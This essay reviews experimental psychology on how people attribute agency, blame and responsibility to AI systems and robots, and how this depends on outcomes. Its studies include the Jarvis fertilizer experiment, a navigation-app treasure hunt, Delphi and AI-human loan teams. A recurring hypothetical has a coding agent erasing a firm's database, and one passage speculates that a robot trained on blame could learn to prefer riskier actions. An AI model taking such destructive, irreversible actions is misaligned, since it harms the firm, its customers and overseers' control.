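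Another pair of experiments tested responses to bad answers rather than violent acts. In an online survey, 402 Americans watched either a humanoid robot or a young woman, both named Ray, respond to moral dilemmas. Some heard only answers that upheld moral norms such as fairness and loyalty, and others heard only answers that violated them. People who thought worse of the robot's answers also tended to see less mind in it and to trust it less. When 92 people put the same dilemmas to Ray in person, those who thought worse of the robot's answers again tended to trust it less, but they did not reliably see less mind in it.

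These correlations are between ratings by the same people, so someone who disliked the robot might have rated it low on everything. Ray also only described what it would do, so there was no outcome to judge.

### The fertilizer experiment

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) kept the machine's behaviour the same while the weather determined the outcome. They recruited 614 people in the United States through an online marketplace and retained the 513 who passed an attention check and did not rush. Each person read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages the potato fields of the farming company Shill & Co.

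Depending on the version of the story, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". Jarvis uses a new fertilizer to increase the yield, either knowing or not knowing that it pollutes the groundwater. In one ending, the season is dry, the pollution is severe and many people nearby suffer serious health consequences. In the other, heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody's health suffers.

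The rain plays the same role as the backup in the two-firm example, so this is the closest experiment so far to the comparison that $\Delta$ requires. However, it compares harm with no harm rather than success with failure, and readers of the story never learn whether Jarvis succeeded in making the potatoes grow better.

Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, each from 1 to 7. They rated the action about equally wrong whether a person, a company or a robot had done it (p = 0.758). Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, with a partial eta squared of 0.219, which is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside.

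To see what the outcome did, let $B$ be the average blame for one kind of agent, and take the difference between the two endings:

$$D = B_{\text{harm}} - B_{\text{no harm}}.$$

Ordinary outcome bias makes $D$ positive, since people usually blame someone more when the outcome is bad. $D$ was positive for the employee and the company when they did not know about the pollution (both p < 0.035), and did not differ significantly from zero when they knew. $D$ was negative for the robot, which participants blamed less when people fell ill than when nobody did (p = 0.047 if it knew about the pollution, p = 0.078 if it didn't). Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect.

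The strongest evidence for this view is the interaction between agent and outcome (p < 0.001, partial eta squared 0.040). But it tests only whether $D$ differs between the employee, the company and the robot. It could be significant if harm increased blame for the employee and the company but did not change blame for the robot. The claim that blame for the robot fell depends on the two comparisons with p-values of 0.047 and 0.078. Neither is convincing alone, especially since Stuart and Kneer had not predicted the effect.

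Together they are more convincing, because they come from separate groups of people and point the same way. Converting them to z-scores and combining them gives

$$z = \frac{1.99 + 1.76}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 2.65,$$

which corresponds to p ≈ 0.008. So the fall is probably more than noise. Still, only 181 people read about the robot, or about 45 for each version, and they all read about the same fertilizer.

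### Whether the robot seemed to know less

People can blame a robot less without seeing less agency in it. Stuart and Kneer asked whether Jarvis knew that the groundwater would be polluted and whether Jarvis wanted to pollute it. These were their closest measures of agency, as they did not ask how well Jarvis could plan or control itself. They conclude that when an AI system causes harm, people attribute less knowledge to it as well as less blame.

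The evidence for the claim about knowledge is weak. The interaction between agent and outcome was not significant for knowledge (p = 0.102) or desire (p = 0.452). People who read that Jarvis knew about the pollution attributed less knowledge to the robot than to the employee when harm followed (p = 0.027), but about the same amount when it didn't (p = 0.910). The difference between the robot's ratings with and without harm had a p-value of 0.053, though the paper labels this a result for blame in the middle of its results on knowledge, presumably by mistake.

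A second set of questions gives further reason to doubt the claim. Participants saw the story again and rated four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Stuart and Kneer were testing whether people credit robots with knowledge only as a figure of speech, but participants did not favor the cautious wordings more for the robot than for the employee. If harm made the robot seem less knowledgeable, the difference should have appeared in these ratings too, but the interaction between agent and outcome was not significant (p = 0.735).

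The preprint has the same figures for knowledge and the same conclusion, but in it Stuart and Kneer also suggested that people blame the robot less because they think it knew less. The published version calls this a plausible hypothesis that needs more research, which is a fairer reading of the numbers. The preprint also lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater intentionally, but neither version reports the answers.

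The story may have left little room for such judgments to change, because it stated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and that the robot could make its own decisions. A story that left both open would better test whether harm changes how much of an agent a machine seems to be.

### Looking for a person to hold responsible

Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people avoid blaming the robot when doing so might let a responsible human escape blame. If nobody gets hurt, it matters little who is blamed, so people blame the robot about as readily as they would blame a person. Once people have fallen ill, someone has to pay compensation or be punished, and a robot is poorly suited to either. Blaming it could leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible. People therefore play down the robot's guilt so that they can keep looking for someone to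 hold responsible.

The preprint offers two other explanations, which the published version drops. The first is that people may use blame to teach. They blame a robot that took a risk and got lucky because it can still learn to be more careful, but after harm occurs they blame the human whose behaviour they see as the real cause. The second is that people may want to make an example of someone, which deters other people but not other robots. Stuart and Kneer point out that this second explanation does not account for why people blame the robot so much when nothing bad happens.

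All these explanations are about what people want blame to accomplish. They could be true even if harm has no effect on perceived agency, since a reader might believe the robot chose the fertilizer and still want Shill & Co. to pay.

They are also untested, because participants who read about the robot rated only the robot. The simplest improvement would be to also ask how much blame Shill & Co. and the robot's designers deserve. If people are trying to keep looking for a culprit, they should blame the humans more and the robot less after harm.

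A more informative experiment would tell people in advance who is at fault. Suppose that in half of the stories Shill & Co. has already admitted fault and compensated everyone who fell ill. People reading those stories would have no need to hold back from blaming the robot, so the inverse outcome effect should shrink or disappear. If harm instead makes the robot look less like an agent, ratings of its planning and self-control should fall about as much after harm whether or not the company has admitted fault. An experimenter could test the teaching explanation by varying whether the robot can learn from criticism, since people have no reason to try to teach a robot that can't learn.

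In the preprint, Stuart and Kneer suggest testing financial losses instead of illness, and comparing a humanoid robot with an AI that is just a box. People might blame a box less from the start, so they would have less blame to withdraw when harm follows.

They also see a practical danger in the effect. People might criticize a robot less when the risks it takes end in harm than when they don't, so a robot that learns from what people tell it could learn to prefer the worse risks. This would require a developer to use blame as a training signal without separately measuring the damage, which seems careless but not impossible.

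### Related experiments on blame

No direct replication of the fertilizer experiment seems to have appeared between 2022 and 2026, but some later work supports parts of the explanation. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions, and found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine. In their third study, blaming one party more went with blaming the other less, so people who want to keep a human answerable would have a reason to blame the machine less. However, the stories varied whether someone broke a norm, so they do not show what happens when the same conduct ends well or badly.

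Experiments on teams suggest something similar. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a morally bad outcome, people held a human more responsible if that human had worked with an AI rather than with another human.

 

We would expect this finding if people look for a person to hold responsible. But the researchers propose a simpler mechanism, perceived autonomy: people may just think an AI has less freedom to act than a human colleague. The finding covers only bad outcomes, so we can't conclude from it that harm makes people look for a human.

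Research on self-driving cars fits the inverse outcome effect less well. Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by Hong in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew as the harm increased. If harm made people judge machines more leniently, the gap should have narrowed. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites four studies in which people held AIs more responsible than humans for such accidents. But the driving studies do not all agree. Nguyen and colleagues mention one that found less blame for the automated driver when both it and a human had made mistakes, and another that found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it covered.

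Hong's result does not refute the fertilizer experiment, because it compares more and less severe crashes rather than harm and no harm. Still, it makes it risky to assume that the inverse outcome effect holds for AI systems in general.

### Good results and helpful agents

If harm can make a machine look less like an agent, a good result might make it look more like one. The best-known evidence that good results suggest an agent comes from research on people's own satisfaction. Gilbert et al. (2000), in *The illusion of external agency*, argue that people underestimate their ability to become happy with whatever they get. When they end up happy, they don't realize they caused it themselves and may credit someone else.

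Tasha Stanton, a pain researcher, explains the reasoning in *The illusion of external agency*, a post for the International Association for the Study of Pain. A woman applies for two jobs and is disappointed to get her second choice. Since she can't change the result, she comes to see that job as the better one, without noticing that she has changed her mind. She now believes she got the best job against the odds. To arrange this, someone would have to know which job was best for her, want her to have it and be able to get it for her. She may conclude that her old boss, the interviewers or God arranged it.

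In separate experiments, Gilbert et al. found that participants who had the chance to generate their own satisfaction were especially likely to conclude that an outside agent had subliminally influenced their choice of partners, had insight into their musical preferences, or had meant well in giving them a stuffed animal. A listener who grows to like a randomly chosen song might likewise credit a music app with understanding their taste, but these experiments do not establish that people would respond this way to software.

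This is compatible with the negative agency bias, because the two studies made different comparisons. Morewedge compared losses with wins, whereas Gilbert et al. compared people who had been able to talk themselves into liking a result with people who had not. People could sometimes attribute good results to a helpful agent and still attribute losses to a hostile one more often.

For machines, a negative $\Delta$ could mean either that failure lowered the agency rating or that success raised it. An experimenter could not tell which without a group that never learns the outcome.

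## The view that people assign agency to protect themselves or to keep a person answerable

When Stanford Medical Center distributed COVID-19 vaccine doses in 2020, only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received one, although some administrators and remote workers were on the list to get one. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) describes how the hospital's leaders apologized and blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms". This spared them from naming a person who had made the mistake. Some protesting residents held signs reading "We don't trust them", but they also chanted "Algorithm sucks".

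If people attribute agency to whatever they want to credit or blame, the same machine can look like an agent to one person and a tool to another. One possible motive is self-protection. In self-serving attribution, people take credit for success and blame failure on something else. Someone who succeeds with a machine's help would describe it as a tool they had used well, while someone who fails would describe it as an agent that chose badly. Another motive is to keep a person answerable, and Stuart and Kneer use this to explain why people blamed the robot less after harm. People with this motive may prefer to see a program as a tool that somebody is using.

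Suppose researchers ask two people connected with each firm in the database example to rate the coding agent. One is the engineer who gave it access to the database, and the other is a customer whose records it erased. At the firm that lost its data, the engineer has a reason to think that the agent acted on its own, and the customer has a reason to think that the firm misused a tool. At the firm with a backup, neither has much at stake. If motives drive the ratings, then

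$$\Delta_{\text{engineer}} > 0 > \Delta_{\text{customer}}.$$

An explanation based only on surprise, or only on harm, predicts that the agency both people attribute to the AI will change in the same direction, because both have heard the same news. Experiments so far have tested parts of this comparison, and many measure how much responsibility people assign to the human but not how much agency they attribute to the AI.

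### A treasure hunt with a random ranking

In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 college students to find three hidden treasures as fast as they could. Each student carried a smartphone with a navigation app, and the researchers encouraged them to think of it as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, the students received reports saying they had ranked either first or 68th out of 74 treasure hunters. These rankings were assigned at random.

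This design isolates the effect of an outcome well. The students had actually used the app, and because chance decided the rankings, the app could not have worked systematically better for the winners. The experiment therefore comes close to measuring $\Delta$ for losing and winning.

The measures are weaker. Students rated their agreement with one statement about the app, that it "deliberately acted in the given way", and one about themselves, that they had felt in control of the game process. The first statement measures something closer to intentionality than to perceived agency.

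Jia and colleagues expected losers to attribute more agency to the app and less to themselves. Ranking had no significant main effect on either attribution (p = 0.15 for the app and p = 0.06 for the self). They interpreted the result for the self as a hint of self-serving bias, but a student who has just learned that they came 68th could reasonably conclude that they had not been in control.

With so few students, a null result means little. If about 15 or 16 people are in each group, the smallest difference that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly

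$$d \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{15.5}} \approx 1.0.$$

For the rating of the app, that is about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. Few effects in this field are so large.

The researchers also measured how sociable each student was, because they expected sociable people to treat the app more like a human teammate. Sociable students did see more intention in it, whether they won or lost. Less sociable students felt more in control after winning than after losing, as self-serving attribution predicts. But they also saw less intention in the app after losing, instead of blaming it for the loss (p = 0.058 for the interaction between sociability and outcome). Jia and colleagues suggest that these students may have seen the whole team as dysfunctional, and so attributed little agency to either member.

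The interaction was of borderline significance in a sample of 31 people, so it could easily be noise. If it is real, $\Delta$ was negative for the people who otherwise showed the most self-serving bias, which is the opposite of the sign the theory predicts.

Still, the game may have given students little to protect. Earlier research that Jia and colleagues review suggests that self-serving bias is stronger when other people are watching, when someone has chosen freely how to act, and when their ego is involved. The students hadn't chosen the app, and losing had almost no consequences for them. An engineer who picked a coding agent and now has to explain the missing database to a manager has much more to protect.

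### One's own car and someone else's

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) provides more direct evidence that motives affect perceived agency. In its first experiment, 391 Americans imagined that either they or a person called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. Each participant read two stories. In one, the owner selects the car's "Assertive" profile, and the car keeps its speed at an intersection and hits a pedestrian. In the other, the owner selects the "Chill" profile, and the car slows down and hits nobody.

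Participants rated the car's agency at 3.9 out of 7 when they imagined owning it and 3.5 when Alex owned it (p = 0.002). The car did the same things in both cases, so its behaviour can't explain the difference. Participants also judged themselves about 2.5 points more leniently than they judged Alex on a 100-point scale, averaged over the two stories. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference in perceived agency accounts for about 1.3 of those points.

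However, participants rated the car only once, after reading both stories. Someone who wants to avoid blame should see more agency in the car after the accident, while someone who wants credit should see less agency in it when it stops safely. A single rating can't separate these reactions, so it gives no value of $\Delta$ for owners or for observers. People may also think more highly of a car they imagine owning, which would raise the rating even if they had no wish to avoid blame. The example Dong and Bocian give of their four agency questions is about how well the car could "feel what is happening around it", which has more to do with sensing than choosing.

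The second experiment tested whether people use an AI system's approval as an excuse. The 587 participants imagined that they or someone called Riley had $10 to divide with a stranger and first consulted Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts. In the selfish version, the person keeps $8. Participants then judged that person on a scale from −50 to 50.

| What Delphi called the $8/$2 split | Judgment of oneself | Judgment of Riley |
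|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

After a selfish choice, participants judged themselves less harshly than Riley only if Delphi had approved of it. If Delphi had disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly, which Dong and Bocian did not expect. After an equal split of the money, participants judged themselves more favorably than Riley regardless of Delphi's advice. They seem to have been willing to share blame for the selfish choice with Delphi, but not credit for the equal split.

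That is the pattern of self-serving attribution, but it concerns only the human. Nobody rated Delphi's agency, and such an excuse may not require agency. A faulty map, for example, is not an agent, but it gives a person who follows it a reasonable excuse for getting lost.

In a third experiment, participants judged a man or a woman who kept $8. When Delphi had approved the choice, participants judged people of their own gender more favorably than people of the other gender (−0.5 against −7.6). When the story didn't mention Delphi, the ratings differed little (−9.9 against −8.6). The motive may therefore extend to protecting people like oneself, although the evidence for the interaction was not especially strong (p = 0.03).

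All three experiments used imagined situations, so no participant had really hit a pedestrian or kept the money. *When AI is fairer than humans* gives some reason to doubt that a greater stake would produce a larger effect for machines. In its three experiments, 1,880 people judged financial decisions that helped them, hurt them or left them unaffected. Participants thought an unfair decision-maker was fairer and more moral when they gained from the decision, but this bias was weaker for AI systems than for people. The experiments examined fairness and morality, not agency, but they suggest that self-interest may influence judgments of machines less than judgments of people.

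### Whether blaming the machine helps anyone else

Seeing a mind in an AI system can protect people only if it takes blame away from them. Joo tested this in three studies by varying how much of a mind an AI system seemed to have and measuring blame. An experiment on the outcome-dependent shift would instead vary the outcome and measure the agency people attribute to the system. All three of Joo's studies included only failures.

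In the second study, 163 people read about an AI system that either gave vaccines to high-status people first or censored important news. Some read an ordinary description of the system, while others read that it was called Tay, was a tall 30-year-old man, and enjoyed hiking and *Star Wars*. The second description raised ratings of the system's agency from 2.88 to 3.69 out of 7, and of its fault from 2.36 to 3.03. It did not significantly change how much fault participants found with the programmers, the company or the government, though the averages for all three were slightly higher.

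The third study, with 101 people, described a video service whose AI system showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old. This time, participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI system and several people and organizations. The AI system's share rose from 5.8% to 10.2% when it was described as "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar, while the company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Joo used one-tailed tests, which gave p-values of 0.04 and 0.045. With two-tailed tests, both would be about 0.09.

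When participants must divide blame into shares that add up to 100%, any increase in the machine's share reduces somebody else's, even if the participant is just as angry with the company as before. When participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, blaming the AI system more did not lead them to blame the company less. So there is only weak evidence that a person or company can escape blame by presenting a machine as an agent.

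People also put little of the blame on the machine. In Joo's first study, 180 people assigned it an average of 7.8% of the responsibility, compared with 40.5% for the programmer and 34.8% for the company. People who saw more mind in the AI system gave it a larger share. Each extra point of perceived experience, meaning the capacity to feel, went with about 4.1 more percentage points of responsibility, compared with about 1.0 for each extra point of perceived agency.

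People don't need to call a machine an agent in order to blame it, since they can just as easily call it a bad tool. An engineer whose database was deleted could say that the coding agent decided to delete it or that the product was defective, and either explanation places the cause outside the engineer. If anything, seeing a machine as competent may make people less likely to blame it. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports on people who failed at a game with a human, robot or computer partner. Those who saw more agency in the robot afterwards were less likely to see it as the cause of the failure. Among those who played with a computer, perceived mind was not significantly related to attributions of either cause or responsibility.

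This study included only failures, and a correlation can't show which judgment came first. But a player who wanted to blame the robot would apparently have gained more by thinking it stupid than by thinking it an agent. Self-serving attribution therefore predicts that people will see the machine as the cause of a failure, but it needs a further assumption to predict that they will also see it as more of an agent.

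### People who work in a team with an AI system

People hold a human more responsible when their teammate is an AI system than when it is another human, which fits a wish to keep a person answerable. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports this effect in four experiments with 1,801 people in total. The stories in all four describe a two-member team that processes loans at a bank. One member is human, and the other is either a second employee or an AI system. An investigation later finds that the team made a mistake, but the stories don't indicate which member was at fault.

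Participants divided responsibility using a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant a larger share for the human. The fourth experiment also varied whether participants imagined being that human or read about an employee called Jo, so researchers can look for both motives in the same data.

| Who worked on the loans | Partner was a colleague | Partner was an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |
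| Jo | 55.1 | 64.1 |

Having an AI partner raised the responsibility people assigned to the human by 9 to 10 points. People also assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they assigned Jo. The two effects appear to add together, since there was no sign of an interaction (p = 0.716).

The gap between oneself and Jo was slightly smaller with an AI partner (8.5 points) than with a colleague (9.8), so people protected themselves about equally in both cases. If people found machines especially easy to blame, the gap should have been larger with the AI partner. This result is hard to reconcile with Dong and Bocian's suggestion that AI gives people extra room to excuse themselves. However, the AI system in the loan stories, unlike the one in theirs, had not endorsed a selfish choice, and an endorsement may be a better excuse than a shared mistake.

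The researchers argue that their effect is strong enough to counteract self-serving bias, but the table supports a weaker claim because the bias remained. In their first experiment, people who worked with an AI system assigned themselves 47.8 points of responsibility, compared with 40.8 for those who worked with a human colleague. They still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI system.

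A wish to find an answerable human probably doesn't explain the extra 9 to 10 points either. That wish should be stronger after a serious harm than after a trivial one. In the second experiment, the team had either falsified clients' finances and lent them more than they could repay, or put the wrong file numbers on applications and made another team work overtime. An AI partner increased the human's responsibility by about 13 points in the serious case and 11 in the trivial one, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.502).

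The researchers tested their explanation, perceived autonomy, by having participants in the second experiment compare the two team members' autonomy on another slider. Participants put the human at about 71 when the partner was an AI system and 53 when it was a colleague. In their analysis, the researchers attributed 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points of responsibility to this difference, leaving more than half unexplained.

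Unlike the responsibility slider, the autonomy slider measures something close to the machine's agency. The severity of the harm had no significant effect on autonomy ratings (p = 0.779), which counts against the idea that people play down a machine's freedom to choose when they most need somebody to blame. The test is imperfect because the stories also involved different acts, falsifying records and mixing up file numbers, and neither story ended well.

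In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked about mind instead, with questions about the ability to tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember and make plans. Participants attributed less mind to the AI system than to a colleague, but this did not explain why they held its partner more responsible. Whether the AI system was free to act seems to have mattered more to them than whether it could think.

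### Ownership of harmful creations

Another way to keep a person answerable for what a creation does is to insist that somebody owns it. In *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026), Stonehouse and Friedman report seven experiments on this with 2,499 people. In most of them, a biologist called Eliza builds a living creature, Krugon, out of human body parts. While she is away, Krugon leaves the lab and either drowns a dog swimming in a pond or saves it from drowning. Participants were more inclined to agree that Eliza owns Krugon if it had drowned the dog than if it had saved the dog.

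Stonehouse and Friedman suggest that people sometimes use ownership to mark who is responsible. Participants may have had no other way to express their disapproval of Eliza, so the third experiment let them agree that she deserved blame but did not own Krugon. They still preferred the statement that she owned it and deserved blame.

In the last experiment, a circus captures Krugon and makes money by exhibiting it. Participants were more willing to give Eliza a share of the profits, and to have Krugon returned to her, if the creature had been helpful. So they gave her more rights over it when they were less inclined to say that she owned it. This makes sense if calling a harmful creature hers is mainly a way to hold her responsible for it.

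Other results fit this view less well. When Eliza had hoped Krugon would be peaceful, participants were about equally likely to say she owned it whether it drowned the dog or saved it. The outcome affected their answers only when she had hoped it would be violent, which surprised the researchers. They also considered whether people who want to blame Eliza adjust their other judgments to justify blaming her. If so, participants should have said she had more control over Krugon when it did harm, but they did not in the two experiments where they were asked about control.

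None of these results measures how much agency people attributed to the creature, and harm can increase perceived ownership without reducing perceived agency. The effect of harm also appeared when Eliza had created a vine or a mold, and nobody needs to deny a mold's agency to hold its maker responsible. Still, people tend to think of owned things as lacking autonomy, and earlier research found that they are less likely to see a created being as owned if it can make decisions.

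The most relevant result for machines comes from the first supplementary experiment, which found no effect of harm on the ownership of robots. Stonehouse and Friedman suggest that people may see robots as plain artifacts, which have owners whatever they do. The same could be true of a coding agent that a company sells by subscription, because an angry customer has no need to establish that it belongs to someone.

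### Credit and blame for the people who use AI

Users may want to take credit for what an AI system does well and pass on the blame for what it does badly, but other people may not agree. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), asked 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore to judge a blogger called Robin, who skims a post and then publishes it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and Robin had written it by hand, with a standard language model, or with a personalized one trained further on Robin's own writing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit Robin deserved for the benefit or how much blame for the harm.

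The table gives the change when Robin used a standard language model instead of writing by hand. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the comparison.

| Country | Change in credit | Change in blame |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

Using the model reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries. It did not significantly reduce the blame in any of them, and in Britain it increased the blame. These effects are the opposite of what a self-serving user would want.

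Before the experiment, Earp and colleagues had proposed that credit depends on effort and skill, while blame requires only carelessness. A language model reduces the need for effort and skill, but Robin was just as careless in every version. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." The results could also suggest that people hold the human responsible when things go wrong and let the machine share the success, but the explanation from Earp and colleagues is simpler.

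The results for the personalized model support this explanation. In Britain, the United States and Singapore, Robin received 14 to 18 points more credit for using it than for using the standard model, and credit was not significantly lower than for writing by hand in any country. Some participants explained that the output drew on Robin's own earlier work. If participants had only been dividing credit between a person and a machine, it is not obvious why training the model on Robin's old posts should have made so much difference. But they rated only what Robin deserved, not the model's agency or its share of the credit, so the points Robin lost did not necessarily go to the model.

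Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 participants to rate how responsible a driver and the car's AI warning system were, from −100 to 100. Participants read scenarios in which the system, which alerts the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash.

Participants assigned some of the responsibility to an active system, and they rated the driver less responsible than when the system was inactive, by 28 points after a crash and by 43 when there was none. They held the active system far more responsible for avoiding a crash than for having one, by 86 points, whereas the driver's rating hardly changed. Longin and colleagues relate this to the inverse outcome effect in the fertilizer experiment. They also mention research on human advisers, who get more of the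 responsibility for good results than for bad ones.

The asymmetry may arise without any motive. If a driver avoids a crash after a warning, the warning probably helped, but if the driver crashes despite it, the system has done its job and the driver has failed. Participants also had no part in the story, so they had nothing of their own to protect.

In a second experiment, 194 people read about crashes with a similar system that did not use AI, and they did not rate the system as more responsible when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with a system only if it involves AI. The contrast between AI and non-AI systems is less sharp for the driver, whose responsibility rating was still 17 points lower when the non-AI system was active. That difference was not significant in the paper's main test, but its confidence interval excludes zero.

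Participants also rated how far they saw the AI system as a tool, which is about the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring whether people see a machine as an agent. They strongly agreed that it was a tool, and the outcome had no significant effect on their answers (p = 0.9). The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, and the researchers ran the crash and no-crash versions as separate stages, so participants were not randomly assigned to an outcome. Even so, responsibility ratings for the system differed greatly between the two versions, with no detectable difference in how far people saw it as a tool.

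## The view that outcomes are fair evidence of agency

When a driver avoids a crash, people don't need a self-serving motive to credit the warning system, and much of the shift in perceived agency could also occur without one. People rarely know what went on inside a machine, and they may be able to learn something about it from the result.

Baron and Hershey argue that a judge who knows only the outcome can reasonably start by assuming that a disaster, such as a space shuttle accident, resulted from bad decisions. They add that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Whether the same reasoning works for agency depends on how often an agent would produce the result and how often the result would happen without one.

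### How a loss can point to an agent

Suppose someone loses a round of an online game and wonders whether a hidden opponent controlled the result or it was random. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an opponent after a loss. It is the probability that an opponent was there and the player lost, divided by the total probability of losing:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{loss})=\frac{P(\text{loss}\mid\text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{loss}\mid\text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})+P(\text{loss}\mid\text{chance})\,P(\text{chance})}$$

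Here $P(\text{agent})$ is the prior, meaning how likely the player thought an opponent was before the round. Let the prior be 0.5, and suppose that a self-interested opponent makes the player lose 80% of the time, while chance does so 50% of the time. After a loss, the probability of an opponent is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.5\times0.5}\approx0.62,$$

and after a win it is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.5\times0.5}\approx0.29.$$

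The difference of 0.33 is a large positive shift, but it involves no bias. Before the round, the player puts the chance of losing at 65%, and the two possible conclusions, weighted by how likely each is, average exactly 0.5. Three losses in a row would raise the probability to 0.80.

If the hidden agent were friendly and made the player win 80% of the time, the probabilities after a win and a loss would swap, and a win would suggest an agent. If the agent were impartial and produced losses as often as chance, the probability would stay at 0.5 after either outcome. So a positive $\Delta$ is not enough to show that people are biased towards seeing agents behind bad events, because they may just think that the agents they are likely to meet are hostile.

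People can reason in roughly this way. In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020) had 90 people aged 7 to 25 choose between two gold mines. One gave gold 80% of the time and the other 20%. On 30% of turns, a character changed what was in the mines. A robber replaced the gold with rocks, a millionaire put gold in both mines, and a sheriff filled them at random. Players knew which character was around but not when it had intervened, and after each turn they said whether they thought it had. They blamed rocks mostly on the robber and credited gold mostly to the millionaire, with the sheriff in between.

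Players also suspected a hidden character somewhat more often when they found rocks, which looks like the negative agency bias. But at least part of this could be good reasoning. A player who finds rocks at the better mine when the robber is around should put the probability that the robber intervened at

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.68.$$

A player who finds gold at the same mine when the millionaire is around should put the probability that the millionaire intervened at only about 0.35, because that mine usually gives gold anyway. Players did not know that the intervention rate was 30%, but the difference would be in the same direction for any rate they assumed, as long as it was the same for both characters. Someone who has chosen well has more reason to look for an outside cause after a bad outcome than after a good one.

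The task came from *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, which reports two experiments with 80 and 255 people. Participants learned less from bad results when a hidden agent was likely to have caused them, as a Bayesian model predicted. People therefore seem to make such inferences when they decide what to do next, as well as when a researcher asks for an explanation.

In Morewedge's *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, participants were more suspicious after losing gambles. This extra suspicion is harder to defend as good reasoning, because participants who accepted that the odds were even and the other person was impartial had no reason for it.

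Participants may not have believed that the other person was impartial. If they thought this person would make them lose 55% of the time, they should put the probability of influence at 0.52 after a loss and 0.47 after a win. A mild suspicion therefore justifies only a small shift. An experimenter could ask participants how often they think the other person makes players lose, and then check whether the shift is larger than their answers justify.

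### From hidden agents to machines

When a coding agent wipes a database, the firm knows a program was involved, and the question is what kind of thing the program is. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies Bayes' rule to this question. It calls a system a "device" when the system is described directly by a rule connecting its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" when it is described by a goal it pursues. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For the neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the device description is a huge list of numbers, while the agent description is just the goal of winning.

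With a prior of 0.5, the probability that a system is an agent, given its inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, is

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)},$$

where $M_g$ is how probable the outputs are according to all the descriptions in terms of goals, and $M_d$ is how probable they are according to all the mechanical ones. The observer in this theory is a computer program, so it is not a model of how people judge machines. But it does make clear what should count as evidence.

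Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. For each balloon, the method counts how many of the triangle's moves were the best available for reaching it. If the triangle heads straight for the red balloon and the recording stops one step short, the evidence that the triangle had a goal is nearly as strong as if it had arrived.

In the two-firm example, the coding agent received the same inputs and ran the same command at both firms. The formula doesn't include the backup, so it gives the same answer for both. An observer who has read the logs should therefore attribute the same amount of agency to the agent at the firm that lost its data as at the other firm.

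Philosophers use the term "resultant luck" for luck in how a person's actions turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes pairs of people with the same intentions and plans whose actions turn out very differently. Philosophers disagree about whether such people deserve different moral assessments, but it would be much stranger to claim that one of them was better at planning.

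An observer who has not read the logs might hear only that an agent deleted a database and that the firm was working again within the hour. Given how little they know, they might reasonably guess that the agent had checked for a backup first. The guess would be wrong, but it would make the agent seem better at planning than if the firm had not recovered.

Success at a difficult task is often better evidence of agency than failure. Suppose that a program that can plan completes a job 60% of the time, while one that issues commands without a plan completes it 1% of the time. If the prior probability that the program can plan is 0.5, success raises it to 0.98 and failure lowers it to 0.29. The fair value of $\Delta$ is then about −0.70, compared with +0.33 for the hidden opponent. This may partly explain why a robot that cheated to win seemed more like an agent than one that cheated to lose.

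How much a success reveals also depends on the task. *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) compares a goalkeeper with someone betting on a spinner. The goalkeeper knows that a striker shoots left only 20% of the time, but dives left and saves the shot. The other player knows that the spinner lands on blue only 20% of the time, but bets on blue and wins.

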